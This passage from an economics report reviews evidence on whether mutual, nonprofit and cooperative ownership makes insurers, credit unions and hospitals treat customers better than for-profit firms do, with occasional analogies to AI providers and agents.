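Lawsuits, like complaints, are one way to measure how insurers treat people. Kerr (2005), in *The Effect of Ownership Structure on Insurance Company Litigation Strategy*, looked at federal lawsuits over insurance contracts and found that mutuals were generally more likely than stock insurers to settle rather than go to trial. This is consistent with mutuals being less aggressive towards their own customers, but it doesn't show that those customers got more money. Jay Feinman, a law professor whose work Cheng and colleagues cite, estimates that insurers settling just before a court date typically cut claims by 40% to 70%.

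An insurer can also let its customers down by leaving the market. Born and colleagues expected stock insurers to drop unprofitable business faster than mutuals, because leaving benefits shareholders, whereas a mutual that stops selling a policy hurts its own members. They studied American liability insurance in the mid-1980s, when court awards rose sharply. The table shows each ownership form's share of premiums in the two kinds of insurance hit hardest, and in home insurance.

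| | Stock insurers, 1984 | Stock insurers, 1991 | Mutuals, 1984 | Mutuals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical malpractice | 58% | 40% | 17% | 17% |
| General liability | 87% | 52% | 11% | 5% |
| Home insurance | 43% | 36% | 54% | 58% |

Mutuals kept their share of malpractice insurance, as the theory predicts, but lost more than half their share of general liability insurance, a larger proportional drop than stock insurers had. The shares also changed because groups of businesses began insuring themselves, so they only roughly measure which insurers pulled back from the market.

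In some lines of insurance, mutuals paid out a slightly larger share of their premiums than stock insurers did. For damage to private cars, their share (after subtracting dividends to policyholders from premiums) was larger in every year from 1984 to 1991, and in 1991 it was 59% compared with 55%. A higher payout could mean generosity, but it could also mean worse drivers or careless pricing. Born and colleagues found no clear overall advantage for either form.

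Evidence from insurance gives little support to the objection that nobody supervises a mutual's managers. According to Schaper's *Stock versus mutual insurers*, most studies have not found mutuals to be less cost-efficient than stock insurers, and some have found them more so. Schaper compared how efficiently the two forms turned staff and capital into insurance between 2002 and 2015. European mutuals and stock insurers became more alike as governments withdrew tax and capital privileges from mutuals and capital rules rewarded insurers that spread their risks. American ones were already similar at the start. Mutuals may be coming to treat customers as stock insurers do, but Schaper did not measure treatment. The complaint gap appeared in American data from the same years, so insurers that operate in similar ways can still differ in how they handle claims.

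### The case against an ownership effect

*Strategic Claim Payment Delays* (Jotikasthira, Kartasheva and colleagues, 2025) does not compare ownership forms, but its findings are the hardest to reconcile with the ownership explanation. It found that American insurers pay claims more slowly after heavy losses, even when the losses came from an unrelated line of business. Insurers with little capital slow down more. State penalties for late payment made no significant difference.

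They also looked at complaints. Insurers with weak finances drew more of them, but so did insurers that paid a larger share of their claims within the year. The likely explanation is that some insurers have customers who know how to complain, and those insurers pay faster because of it. If stock insurers have more of these customers, they could draw more complaints than mutuals while treating customers equally well or better. Mutuals might also draw fewer complaints because their loyal members put up with delays that others would report, just as the farmers avoided small claims for their neighbours' sake.

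Insurers that changed ownership form give a cleaner test, but Cheng and colleagues' data included fewer than 30 of them. Complaints were higher under stock ownership. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few cases the test could easily have missed a real effect.

The labels "stock" and "mutual" are also imprecise, because mutuals own some stock companies. In 1991 these subsidiaries wrote almost a third of American property and casualty premiums. If the complaint study counted them by their legal form, some of its stock insurers ultimately belonged to policyholders. One reason for the arrangement, according to Born and colleagues, is that a mutual's managers can then receive shares in the subsidiary as an incentive. In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, this raises d, the value to a manager of a dollar inside the organisation, without changing who owns the parent.

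A difference in customers could explain the 21% gap on its own. It less easily explains why stock insurers drew more complaints about claims but not about prices, or why complaints jumped in places that a disaster had missed. Ownership probably accounts for some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much. Mutuals also delayed and underpaid claims.

### Health insurers that became for-profit

The health economist Leemore Dafny studied Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, American health insurers that were traditionally nonprofits, after plans in 11 states became for-profit companies. In *Does It Matter if Your Health Insurer Is For Profit?* (2019), Dafny found that where the converting plan had a large market share, both it and its rivals raised premiums. More people there also enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, probably because some of them had lost private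 cover.

The nonprofit plans had apparently been charging less than they could have, which supports the view that ownership matters. Because the same plan served the same market before and after the change, the comparison avoids much of the problem of customers choosing their insurer. The result also partly supports the sceptics, since a for-profit insurer needed a large market share to exploit the change. Premiums are easy to see, so the study is better evidence about prices than about hidden quality. An AI provider whose users have no good alternative might raise its subscription price after converting to for-profit ownership without steering anyone.

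### Lemonade's record

Lemonade, which sells home and renters' insurance through an app, is the closest this industry has to a test of the PBC model. It has advertised that it gains nothing by refusing a claim because it keeps a fixed fee and gives leftover premiums to charity. The California Department of Insurance's *California Consumer Complaint Study* (2026) lists the number of justified complaints per 100,000 homes insured for a year, including rented homes. The figures for 2022 come from the previous edition, the *Homeowners Complaint Composite Report*.

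| Insurer | Ownership | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemonade | Listed PBC | 4.9 | 11.7 | 20.7 | 6.3 |
| Allstate | Listed stock company | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| State Farm General | Stock company owned by a mutual | 1.4 | 1.6 | 11.9 | 6.1 |
| Nationwide Mutual | Mutual | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Amica Mutual | Mutual | 8.2 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 15.8 |

Lemonade ranked 43rd of 50 large insurers in both 2024 and 2025. Allstate, whose charter has no public purpose, did better than Lemonade in all four years. Mutuals appear at both the top and bottom of the table, but some ratios are based on few complaints, with seven behind Amica's ratio of 15.8 and 27 behind Lemonade's 6.3.

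Lemonade also does poorly in other regulators' data. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Company Details* gives it a complaint index between 400 and 735 for 2021 to 2024, when the average on such indexes is usually 100, but no year had more than eight complaints. NerdWallet's *Lemonade Renters Insurance Review 2026* (2026) found that, adjusted for premiums, Lemonade had a very high share of home insurance complaints in three years of national figures. That adjustment may be unfair to a company that sells many cheap renters' policies, but Lemonade also ranks near the bottom in California, which adjusts for the number of homes insured.

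Lemonade differs from Allstate in much more than its charter. It is young, and software settles about 55% of its claims with no human involved, according to its annual report as quoted by Dimension Labs, which sells customer feedback analysis. The complaints may come from inexperience or automation. One company cannot show that PBC status makes an insurer worse, but Lemonade's customers have had no visible benefit from it when they make a claim.

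## Evidence from credit unions and banks

Complaints to regulators are only a rough measure of how insurers treat people. American lending provides fuller evidence, because credit agencies track most adults' loans monthly and customer-owned credit unions compete with banks for the same borrowers. Like an AI agent's provider, a lender can earn more when its customer accepts a worse deal.

A credit union is a cooperative bank owned by the people who save and borrow there. Each member has one vote for the board, regardless of how much money they keep in the credit union, and nearly all directors are unpaid volunteers. Credit unions cannot issue shares, so they build up capital from past surpluses. They are nonprofits and return money to members mainly through better interest rates. CU Times (2025) reports that more than 142 million Americans use them. *Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with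 Credit Unions* (Shahidinejad, 2024) lists the largest, Navy Federal, with about 10 million members, and a Baptist church's credit union with 100.

Credit union members must share an employer, an association or a place. Regulators have loosened this rule, and many credit unions now admit anyone who lives or works in a certain area. Credit unions pay no federal income tax on their profits because of their mission to serve ordinary savers and borrowers, "especially persons of modest means". This exemption complicates any comparison with banks.

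Few credit union members vote, as in large mutuals, but managers may still be less tempted than bank managers to put profit ahead of members' interests. Shahidinejad cites research by van Rijn, Zeng and Hueth, who argue that credit unions reward their executives less for raising profits than banks do. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, that would make d, the value to a manager of a dollar inside the organisation, lower at a credit union than at a bank.

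### Cheaper mortgages and car loans

Shahidinejad combined government mortgage records with files from the credit agency TransUnion. American lenders report most mortgages to the government, including the lender's name, the loan amount and the borrower's income. TransUnion supplied a random tenth of its files, which include balances and missed payments. Neither source includes borrowers' names, so Shahidinejad matched loans by year, neighbourhood and amount, and kept only unique matches. This left about 2.3 million mortgages from 2004 to 2017. The credit files don't include interest rates, but Shahidinejad could work out a loan's rate from its term and its balance in two different months.

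People who choose a credit union may differ from bank customers in ways the data don't record. To address this, Shahidinejad measured credit unions' share of the bank and credit union branches within 10 kilometres of each home, giving closer branches more weight. Moving from a neighbourhood with a fairly low share to one with a fairly high share raised the proportion of buyers who used a credit union from 20% to 27%. If people don't choose houses for the nearby credit unions, the extra seven buyers in every hundred used one largely because of where the branches were. If the average mortgage rate in the second neighbourhood were 0.02 percentage points lower, with everything else equal, those seven would account for the whole difference, so each would be paying about 0.3 points less.

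The table gives the results in percentage points. "Small" banks are those roughly no bigger than the largest credit union.

| How much lower credit unions' mortgage rates were | Than small banks' | Than large banks' |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Adjusting for the borrower, loan and area | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Also using the location of branches | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Every figure in the large-bank column could be due to chance, so the study shows only that credit unions were cheaper than banks of similar size. The 0.30-point gap is worth about $1,190 in today's money on a $200,000 mortgage kept for seven years.

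The gap nearly triples in the last row, which is odd. If credit unions attract safer borrowers, removing that advantage should shrink the gap. Shahidinejad's explanation is that the method measures the effect on people who borrow from whoever is nearby, and that these people gain the most from being near a cheap lender because they shop around least. That is plausible, but areas with many credit union branches might also differ in ways the adjustments miss, so 0.11 is the more cautious figure.

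Credit unions also varied their rates less with the borrower's risk. They undercut banks most for people in the bottom 30% to 40% of credit scores. The advantage was greatest for mortgages made between 2004 and 2008, when up to a quarter of bank mortgages carried a high interest rate. Credit unions made few such loans. This is good evidence that ownership matters, because the difference was largest when the temptation to overcharge was greatest. But the two groups' rates have converged since 2011, after the financial crisis and the stricter law that followed, which is consistent with the sceptics' belief that regulation can have the same effect.

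The gap is wider for car loans. Shahidinejad applied the same method to 7.8 million loans and found that credit unions charged 0.46 points less than banks. Van Rijn, Zeng and Hellman (2021) also found cheaper car loans at credit unions, using a national survey of household finances.

Dealers arrange more than eight in ten American car loans. A dealer collects quotes from several lenders, typically adds a markup, and shows the buyer a single offer. The dealer is in much the same position as an AI agent that buys insurance, and a credit union's members have no control over the dealer.

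### Safer borrowers

Credit unions' loans could look cheap only because their borrowers are less likely to default. Shahidinejad, Stillerman and van Rijn (2025), in *Non-Profits, Competition, and Risk Segmentation in Consumer Lending Markets*, studied a tenth of Americans' car loans since 2005 and found that credit unions' borrowers had higher credit scores. At any given score below about 700, they also defaulted less than other lenders' borrowers.

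The first difference alone can create a large gap. In these data, borrowers with scores of 740 or more paid 4.09% on average, and those between 580 and 739 paid 6.92%. Suppose a bank and a credit union both charged those rates, but 60% of the credit union's borrowers were in the higher-score group and only 45% of the bank's. The average rate would be 5.22% at the credit union and 5.65% at the bank, a gap of about 0.4 points even though both charged the same rates to borrowers in the same group.

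Researchers can adjust for credit scores, as Shahidinejad did, but not for differences between borrowers that the scores don't capture. Suppose that among people with the same score, careful borrowers default 2% of the time and careless ones 6%, and that each default costs the lender half the loan. If 70% of the credit union's borrowers and 40% of the bank's are careful, their default rates will be 3.2% and 4.4%. The bank then loses an extra 0.6% of the money it lends, and to recover that over a five-year loan it has to charge a little over 0.2 points more a year. With these invented numbers, hidden differences between borrowers would explain about half of the 0.46-point gap on car loans, even if the bank wanted no more profit than the credit union.

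Differences in default risk cannot fully explain why credit unions charged borrowers less than banks did. Borrowers with the best credit scores hardly ever defaulted at either kind of lender, and credit unions still charged them less.

Shahidinejad and colleagues also studied why safer borrowers go to credit unions, by following car loans around 12 large bank mergers. Where a merger sharply reduced competition, banks raised their rates by 0.08 percentage points and credit unions cut theirs by 0.16. Defaults then rose among the banks' borrowers and fell among the credit unions'. The researchers think careful borrowers care more about the rate because they expect to repay in full, so they are quicker to leave an expensive bank. When these borrowers move to a credit union, its losses fall, and because it only needs to break even, it can pass the saving on. The changes in defaults were not statistically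 significant in every version of the test, though the changes in rates were more consistent.

On this account, ownership causes part of the selection effect, because credit unions' low prices attract safe borrowers, who help keep those prices low. This effect would disappear if every lender became a credit union, because careless borrowers would have to borrow from credit unions too.

Credit unions may also turn risky people away. *Who Consumes the Credit Union Subsidies?* (DeYoung, Goddard and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that credit unions rejected mortgage applications in poorer neighbourhoods twice as often as small banks did. It also cites a government survey in which credit union members were better off than bank customers. In Shahidinejad's mortgage data, credit unions and banks had similar rejection rates overall. Either way, credit unions seem to have treated their members well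 without doing much for the people of modest means the law was meant to help.

### What the tax exemption pays for

*Exemption of credit union income*, a page from the White House budget office (OMB), explains that the tax exemption covers the profits a credit union keeps. At the current federal rate of 21%, a bank has to earn about $1.27 to add a dollar to its capital, while a credit union has to earn only a dollar.

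*After 90 Years, It Is Time to Wean Credit Unions off Taxpayer Subsidies*, a Tax Foundation article by Hodge that argues for abolishing credit unions' exemption from corporate income tax, reports that Congress's tax economists valued the exemption at $2.8 billion for 2024. Credit unions had $1.63 trillion of loans outstanding that year, so spending the whole exemption on cheaper loans would have cut their rates by 0.17 percentage points. Until 2018, however, the corporate tax rate was 35%. At that rate, the exemption would have saved credit unions $4.7 billion on the same profits, or 0.29 points, enough to pay for the entire mortgage gap in Shahidinejad's study.

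That is an upper limit, because savers get much of the money. DeYoung and colleagues compared about a thousand credit unions with similar small banks from 2005 to 2017. The credit unions gave up profit worth 0.75% of their assets each year, and the researchers attributed slightly more than half of this to the tax exemption and the rest to having no shareholders to pay. Almost all of the benefit that reached members through prices was higher interest on deposits, with little sign of cheaper loans. If savers received half of the value of the exemption, the other half would cover about half of the 0.30-point gap on mortgages and a third of the gap on car loans.

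Van Rijn, Zeng and Hellman reached a similar figure using a different method. Hodge reports their finding that, over 18 years, credit unions' car loans saved borrowers 163% more than the exemption was worth. Even if credit unions had put the whole exemption into car loans, it would have covered only 38% of that saving.

A fair guess is that credit unions' tax exemption explains between a third and a little over half of their better rates. Safer borrowers explain some of the remainder, and the absence of shareholders probably explains the rest. A user-owned AI provider could not count on the same tax break, so its users should expect a smaller discount than credit union members get.

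### Credit unions that became banks

Some credit unions have given up their charters to become banks. The San Francisco Fed's *Credit Unions, Conversions, and Capital* (2007) lists their usual reasons as freedom to serve any customer, fewer limits on lending and easier access to capital. In exchange, they pay income tax and accept more regulation.

Heinrich and Kashian (2008), in *Credit Union to Mutual Conversion*, compared interest rates at 175 lenders, allowing for size, taxes and salaries, among other things. They found that banks and converted credit unions both offered customers significantly worse rates than credit unions did. CU Times reported these averages when the study first came out:

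| | Credit unions | Converted credit unions | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New car loan | 5.17% | 5.83% | 7.21% |
| Money market savings account | 1.19% | 1.01% | 0.86% |

On car loans, the converted lenders charged 0.66 points more than credit unions and 1.38 points less than banks. This fits the idea that conversion raises costs for customers, but the study didn't compare the same lenders' rates before and after they converted. Lenders that already charged more may have been more likely to convert. American Banker's *CUs That Convert to Banks Not as Good a Deal for Consumer* adds that only 30 of the lenders had converted and that a credit union association commissioned the study. Kashian, a former credit union manager, thought taxes explained "a large part" of the difference.

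It is hard to blame shareholders for the higher rates, because these credit unions had become mutual savings banks, which still belong to their customers, at least on paper. Some lenders later take a second step and sell shares to investors. The higher rates may therefore reflect taxes, or managers who were already preparing for such a sale, which can be lucrative for insiders. In *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts*, a history of savings banks that sold shares, Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox conclude that the early conversions raised capital for lenders that were short of it. They find that since the early 1990s the converting banks have usually had plenty of capital, and conversion has moved its value from the members to insiders and outside investors.

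### What a borrower cannot check

An interest rate is a price that anyone can compare across lenders, although this takes effort, and a car buyer who sees only the dealer's offer may not bother. Contract failure is more likely in how a lender treats borrowers who fall behind, since nobody can tell from a mortgage contract how patient the lender will be.

Three years after taking out a mortgage, 0.7% of credit union borrowers in Shahidinejad's data were at least 90 days late, compared with 1.4% at small banks and 1.6% at large ones. About one in 40 credit union borrowers had a bankruptcy on file, compared with one in 34 bank borrowers. But credit union borrowers' credit records had been improving faster than bank borrowers' before they took out the mortgage, so part of the difference comes from who borrows from credit unions. In the estimates that use branch locations, credit union borrowers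 also did better than small-bank borrowers, but these estimates are much less precise, and the results for large banks are mixed.

The most direct evidence on hidden quality comes from mortgages that were already 90 days late. Credit unions let 4.1% of these borrowers postpone or reduce payments, compared with 3.4% at small banks. The late loans led to foreclosure, debt collection or a similar outcome in 28% of cases at credit unions and 32% at small banks. These differences are small, and Shahidinejad did not adjust them for borrowers' circumstances.

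Credit unions may be more patient because they keep their loans. They sold 30% of their mortgages to other investors within the calendar year, compared with 60% at small banks and 68% at large ones. A lender that sells a mortgage gets its money back and loses little if the borrower later defaults, much as an agent that sells policy B loses nothing when the insurer refuses a claim. Mortgages from lenders that rarely sold them went bad less often, regardless of who owned the lender. A bank could keep its loans too, so this part of the credit union advantage doesn't depend on ownership, which supports the sceptics.

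The results for credit cards and small personal loans are less stable. Wilkinson (2025), in *Credit Unions and Low-Income Areas*, matched people in poorer areas who had similar credit histories. Among those with weak credit, people who opened a credit union account fell behind less often afterwards than people who went to another lender, by about four percentage points. That result excludes the first 21 months of each credit card, when many banks charge no interest. With those months included, the other lenders' customers did better. Wilkinson suggests that credit unions know more about their applicants and choose them better, which would not mean that they treat borrowers more kindly.

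The most damaging evidence against credit unions concerns fees. In November 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered Navy Federal to refund $80 million to customers and pay a $15 million penalty for charging overdraft fees on card purchases made when the customer's account showed enough money. Banking Dive calls it the largest penalty ever against a credit union for such conduct. The payment might go through days later, and Navy Federal charged the fee if the balance had dropped by then, so members could be charged even if they had checked their balance before paying. According to CU Times' *CFPB Ends $95M Action Against Navy Federal* (2025), the CFPB also found that the credit union had not disclosed certain cutoff times.

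Todd Harper, then chair of the agency that supervises credit unions, said these practices ran counter to credit unions' legal mission (Reg Report, *In a big OOPS, nation's largest credit union must pay $95 million*, 2024). Navy Federal (2024) said it believed it had followed the law.

On July 1, 2025, under a new administration, the CFPB cancelled the order and waived any failure to comply with it. The *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) gives no reason. American Banker's *CFPB drops Navy Federal's $95 million overdraft settlement* reports that this freed the credit union from both the penalty and the refunds. Two unnamed CFPB employees told the newspaper that Navy Federal had asked for the release. If they are right, Navy Federal asked to be excused from refunding the customers who own it.

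This case shows that a lender without shareholders can still profit from charges its customers can't foresee, though one case cannot show that credit unions mislead people as often as banks do. The money stayed in the organisation, where it could support better rates for other members. Spread over 10 million members, $80 million is $8 each, so most members had little reason to complain, and those who kept healthy balances may have gained. A user-owned AI provider that pooled its insurance commissions would create the same conflict between its members.

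Members would also find it hard to see whether managers gained from such fees. Federally chartered credit unions don't have to file the annual return on which most other American nonprofits disclose executives' pay. Hodge notes that in 2006 government auditors asked the credit union regulator to make pay more transparent, and that 17 years later it had not done so satisfactorily.

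## Evidence from hospitals that changed from nonprofit to for-profit

A hospital patient can judge the food and the staff's manners, but not whether an overworked nurse missed a symptom or the hospital skipped a test to save money. Insurance customers face much the same problem, but few insurers in the complaint study had changed ownership type. Hundreds of American hospitals have done so while still treating people in the same town. Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, counted 180 that changed from government or private nonprofit to for-profit ownership between 1984 and 1995, and 148 that went the other way. Conversions still happen in both directions. In October 2026, Oregon agreed to let the for-profit owner of a hospital in Springfield become a nonprofit (Eckert, 2026, *State approves transitioning owner of McKenzie-Willamette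 hospital to nonprofit*).

### Why conversions are better evidence, and how they can mislead

Many studies compare nonprofit and for-profit hospitals without following any hospital through a change from one type to the other, and their results often favour nonprofits. In *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, 71% of nurses at for-profit hospitals reported unsafe staffing levels, compared with 54% at nonprofits. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, describes a pooled analysis of 15 studies that found higher death rates at investor-owned hospitals.

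Hospital companies choose where to operate, and they may choose places where care was already worse. *Hospital Ownership Conversions* (Sloan 2002) reviews McClellan and Staiger's study of elderly heart patients. When they compared hospitals within the same county, the gap in deaths between for-profits and nonprofits shrank by about half. A hospital that converts stays in the same place and keeps many of the same patients, so a change in its results is more likely to come from the new owner.

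Comparing hospitals before and after they convert can mislead, because financially healthy hospitals seldom convert. Researchers asked 16 hospitals that had changed owner between 1993 and 1996 why they did so, and all but one cited current or expected financial trouble. Suppose that 8% of a failing hospital's patients die one year, 9% the next and 10% the year after. A company then buys it, and 11% die. The sale may not have caused the increase, since the death rate was already rising by one percentage point a year. The comparison can also understate the harm of for-profit ownership, because a buyer with cash to replace old equipment might improve care enough to hide the effect of cutting staff.

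Sloan adds that the alternative to conversion was often closure, which would have been worse for many patients than a somewhat lower-quality hospital. Changing a hospital's legal form also does not clear its debts. *Tenor Health's Pennsylvania hospital turnaround ends in bankruptcy* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that Tenor Health, a nonprofit, took over a closed Pennsylvania hospital from the for-profit chain Steward in 2025, and that its attempt to revive the hospital ended in bankruptcy.

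### Deaths in the first two years

Picone and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the new owner from that of problems the hospital already had. They linked a national survey of older Americans to the records of Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The survey recorded whether people could walk, wash and manage money before they went into hospital, so the researchers could adjust for frailty as well as diagnosis. Of the 73,503 admissions in the sample, 2,592 were to 133 hospitals that became for-profit.

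The table compares each group of patients with similar patients the same hospital admitted at least five years before it converted. It shows the difference in the chance of dying within a year of admission, in percentage points.

| When the hospital admitted the patient | Hospitals that became for-profit | Hospitals that stopped being for-profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 years before the change | −0.1 | −10.8 |
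| 1–2 years before | −1.9 | +1.2 |
| Year of the change | −0.1 | −4.9 |
| 1–2 years after | +9.2 | −7.4 |
| 3 or more years after | +0.1 | −11.2 |

Death rates at hospitals that became for-profit were flat until the conversion, so a long decline in quality cannot explain the jump afterwards. Staff numbers were lowest in the same two years that death rates jumped. The wage bill fell faster than the number of staff, which suggests that the hospitals lost their more skilled people. Three or more years after converting, the hospitals' operating margins (the share of revenue left after running costs) were six percentage points higher than they had been five or more years before. Medicare paid a fixed price for each stay, whatever the quality, so cutting costs was an obvious way to earn more from Medicare patients.

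The timing of the deaths fits the theory that the aspects of quality people can't check suffer first. Deaths rose by only three points within 30 days and five points within six months, neither statistically significant. Families and doctors notice when people die on the ward, but few people will blame the hospital if someone dies at home eight months after a hurried discharge without the right heart drugs.

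Picone and colleagues think the new managers cut too far in pursuit of profit, then restored some staff once they saw the results. But any change of owner might disrupt a hospital. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) found that hospitals reduced spending and jobs after a hospital group bought them, whether or not the group was Catholic. The best evidence against this objection comes from hospitals that gave up for-profit status. They also changed owners, but their death rates did not rise and their staff numbers grew.

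That answer is weaker than it looks because the estimates in the right-hand column are so erratic. The column shows deaths almost 11 points lower three to four years before the change, which a change of owner can hardly have caused. It covers only 949 admissions, too few to rule out that these conversions also did some harm.

The nine-point rise is also based on only about 200 admissions in the first two years after a hospital became for-profit, so it represents about 18 more deaths than expected. With so few patients, an estimate had to exceed about seven points to be statistically significant, so the study could have detected a true rise of two or three points only if chance had exaggerated it. A second method, which compared hospitals within an area instead of each hospital with itself, gave a rise of 12 points at first and five points after three years. Both methods suggest that some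 patients died because of the conversions, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many.

### Studies that found less harm

Sloan also analysed hospital records from 1988 to 1996, which cover far more patients but stop when the patient goes home. Conversion to for-profit ownership had no effect on deaths in hospital. However, among older patients admitted for another reason, such as a stroke or a broken hip, the share who developed pneumonia rose from 3.8% before conversion to 5.0% afterwards, while it stayed at 4.2% in hospitals that did not convert. About half of the rise remained after Sloan adjusted for patient and hospital differences. Good nursing prevents many of these infections, so one would expect them to rise after staff cuts.

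It could also come partly from how hospitals record diagnoses. Sloan counted a complication when the hospital listed pneumonia among the patient's secondary diagnoses, and hospitals that convert seem to become more likely to record diagnoses that raise their payments. Silverman and Skinner, whose work Sloan reviews, studied how hospitals billed Medicare for pneumonia and other chest infections between 1989 and 1996. The share of cases in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, by 23 at those that stayed for-profit and by 37 at nonprofits that converted. Medicare could not easily check these diagnoses, so the larger increase after conversion is also evidence that a new owner changes how a hospital treats a customer that has to trust it.

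In 2014, Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha published the most reassuring study. They compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 that did not, matched by size, teaching status and local market. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* summarises the results. Margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and 0.4 at the others. Death rates, scores for following recommended treatment, and the proportion of poor, disabled or minority patients did not change meaningfully.

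Greater outside scrutiny may explain the difference. By the 2000s Medicare was publishing hospitals' quality scores and groups such as Leapfrog were campaigning for safer care, so managers had more to lose from careless cuts. If so, disclosure partly replaced the protection that nonprofit ownership had given patients, as sceptics about ownership would expect. But it did not replace all of it. Applied Radiology's *Study Links Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions to Higher Emergency Department Mortality* describes a study that compared 49 hospitals acquired by private equity firms to 293 similar hospitals, using data from 2009 to 2019. After the acquisitions, deaths among Medicare patients in emergency departments rose by seven per 10,000 visits, or 13%, and the researchers suspect staff cuts. The study covers only private equity buyers and doesn't isolate hospitals that had been nonprofit.

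The period over which a study counts deaths also matters. American hospital statistics usually count deaths within 30 days of admission, and Picone and colleagues found no significant rise at 30 days either, so the studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest.

The comparison hospitals in the 2014 study were also not matched on finances, and the converting hospitals started with lower margins. Hospitals often do better after a bad year, whoever owns them, so some of the gain in margins might have come without a sale. New money from the buyer might also have made up for cuts elsewhere, leaving the quality scores unchanged.

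The number of patients probably explains most of the disagreement. Joynt and colleagues, with 237 hospitals, could measure death rates much more precisely than Picone and colleagues could with about 200 admissions. A nine-point rise would mean over a third more patients dying within a year, and the larger study would probably have detected a change of that size. The safest conclusion is that conversions in the 1980s and 1990s temporarily raised death rates, probably by less than nine points, and that the average conversion since then has not raised them enough to show up in standard statistics.

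### Services that lose money

Christoph Herpfer, a finance professor at the Darden School of Business, complained to the school that earlier research could confirm "whatever belief you had going in". In *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* (2024), Herpfer, Lin and Maturana used changes in state law to try to get around the problem of financial distress.

If two nonprofit hospitals are equally short of money, but only one is in a state where the attorney general must approve any sale to a company, the other is more likely to convert, for a reason unrelated to its finances. If the two states are otherwise similar, a later difference between their hospitals probably comes from conversion.

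The researchers gave each state a score from zero to three for each year. A state got one point for requiring the attorney general's consent, one for requiring another agency's consent, and one for requiring a permit for major health care investments. They followed 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Higher scores made these conversions rarer but had no measurable effect on conversions in the other direction or on mergers in general. (A buyer can still dispute the terms after a sale, as the hospital company HCA is doing in North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026).)

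This method fails if the laws affected hospitals in some other way. The permits are the obvious concern because they restrict investment directly, but the results were stronger when the researchers used only the two consent rules.

Hospitals that became for-profit spent less on their emergency rooms and treated fewer low-income patients on Medicaid, which usually pays less than the cost of care. They were less likely to offer social workers and had fewer intensive care beds for nonsurgical patients, but they added intensive care beds for surgical patients, who are profitable. Emergency visits and costs rose at nearby nonprofits, which suggests that some patients the converted hospitals no longer treated went there instead.

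The size of the emergency room effect is hard to believe. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in the likelihood of being for-profit reduced emergency spending by an estimated $55,000 a bed, but the average hospital spent only about $40,000 a bed. Herpfer and colleagues explain that the method measures the effect on hospitals that only the law kept from converting, which were probably in deep trouble. Even so, those hospitals could have cut that much only if they had been spending far more than average. The direction of the effect is more convincing, because simpler comparisons mostly found reductions too.

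Earlier studies disagreed about care for people who cannot pay. Thorpe and colleagues, whom Sloan cites, found that unpaid care fell from 5.3% to 4.7% of revenue when private nonprofits became for-profit, and from 5.2% to 2.7% when government hospitals did. In Sloan's own data, hospitals were as willing to admit uninsured and Medicaid patients after converting as before. But those data cover only admitted patients. Many uninsured people go to the emergency room and then go home, so a hospital could cut back on emergency care for them without changing Sloan's figures.

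Herpfer and colleagues' explanation is partly about tax. To stay tax-exempt, an American nonprofit hospital has to run an emergency room open to everyone, accept Medicaid patients and spend its surplus on things like care and training. A hospital that converts no longer has to meet these conditions, and the services they protect are the ones that shrink. The hospitals may have provided these services because their tax exemption required it, rather than because they had no shareholders. If so, a government could pay an investor-owned hospital to provide the same services, and sceptics would be right that the rules matter more than the owner.

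### Who sits on the board

In the subset of hospitals for which Herpfer and colleagues had data on directors, boards also became more likely after conversion to include someone with a business or law degree (up 27 percentage points) and less likely to include a doctor (down 38 points). Doctors are the directors most likely to recognise poor care, so their departure could make the new owner's cuts harder to question. These figures come from a simple comparison that doesn't use the changes in state law, so the hospitals' financial troubles may account for some of the difference.

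Clinical staff can lose seats on the board and still influence patient care. Another study that Sloan reviews compared 16 hospitals that had changed owner with 22 that had not, and found that doctors and nurses had more say in decisions at the hospitals that had changed. The researchers suggest that the new owners may have given staff more say to overcome their resistance. This helped with decisions about individual patients, but probably less with decisions such as whether to keep a loss-making clinic open.

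### Government hospitals under private operators

Most of these studies count government hospitals as nonprofits, although government hospitals can rely on public money to cover losses and often treat people whom other hospitals avoid. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared 258 government hospitals that passed to private control between 2000 and 2018 with government hospitals that did not. The new operators could be nonprofits or companies, so the study measures the effect of leaving government control, not of gaining shareholders.

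Before becoming for-profit, these hospitals had losses equal to 4% of their revenue. Afterwards, average revenue per patient rose by about 6%, enough for a small surplus, and the hospitals employed fewer staff per patient. They treated 8% fewer patients in total and 15% fewer on Medicaid. Neighbouring hospitals seem to have absorbed the non-Medicaid patients, but hospital stays by Medicaid patients fell by 4% across the local market. That drop was 12% in markets dominated by a few hospitals and not measurable where patients had more choice, which suggests that competition protected Medicaid patients.

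A revised version of the paper also finds more deaths among elderly patients. It estimates that the 258 privatisations were causing about 920 extra deaths a year by the end of the period and saving local governments $694 million a year, about $750,000 per death. That is three or four deaths per hospital per year, too few for patients or their families in any one town to notice. A shortage of nurses may not be the cause, since SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that privatisation did not affect nursing staff.

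Research elsewhere has found similar results. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a review by Benjamin Goodair and colleagues of 13 studies that followed hospitals in several rich countries before and after privatisation. The review found that quality typically got worse.

### What nonprofit hospitals charge

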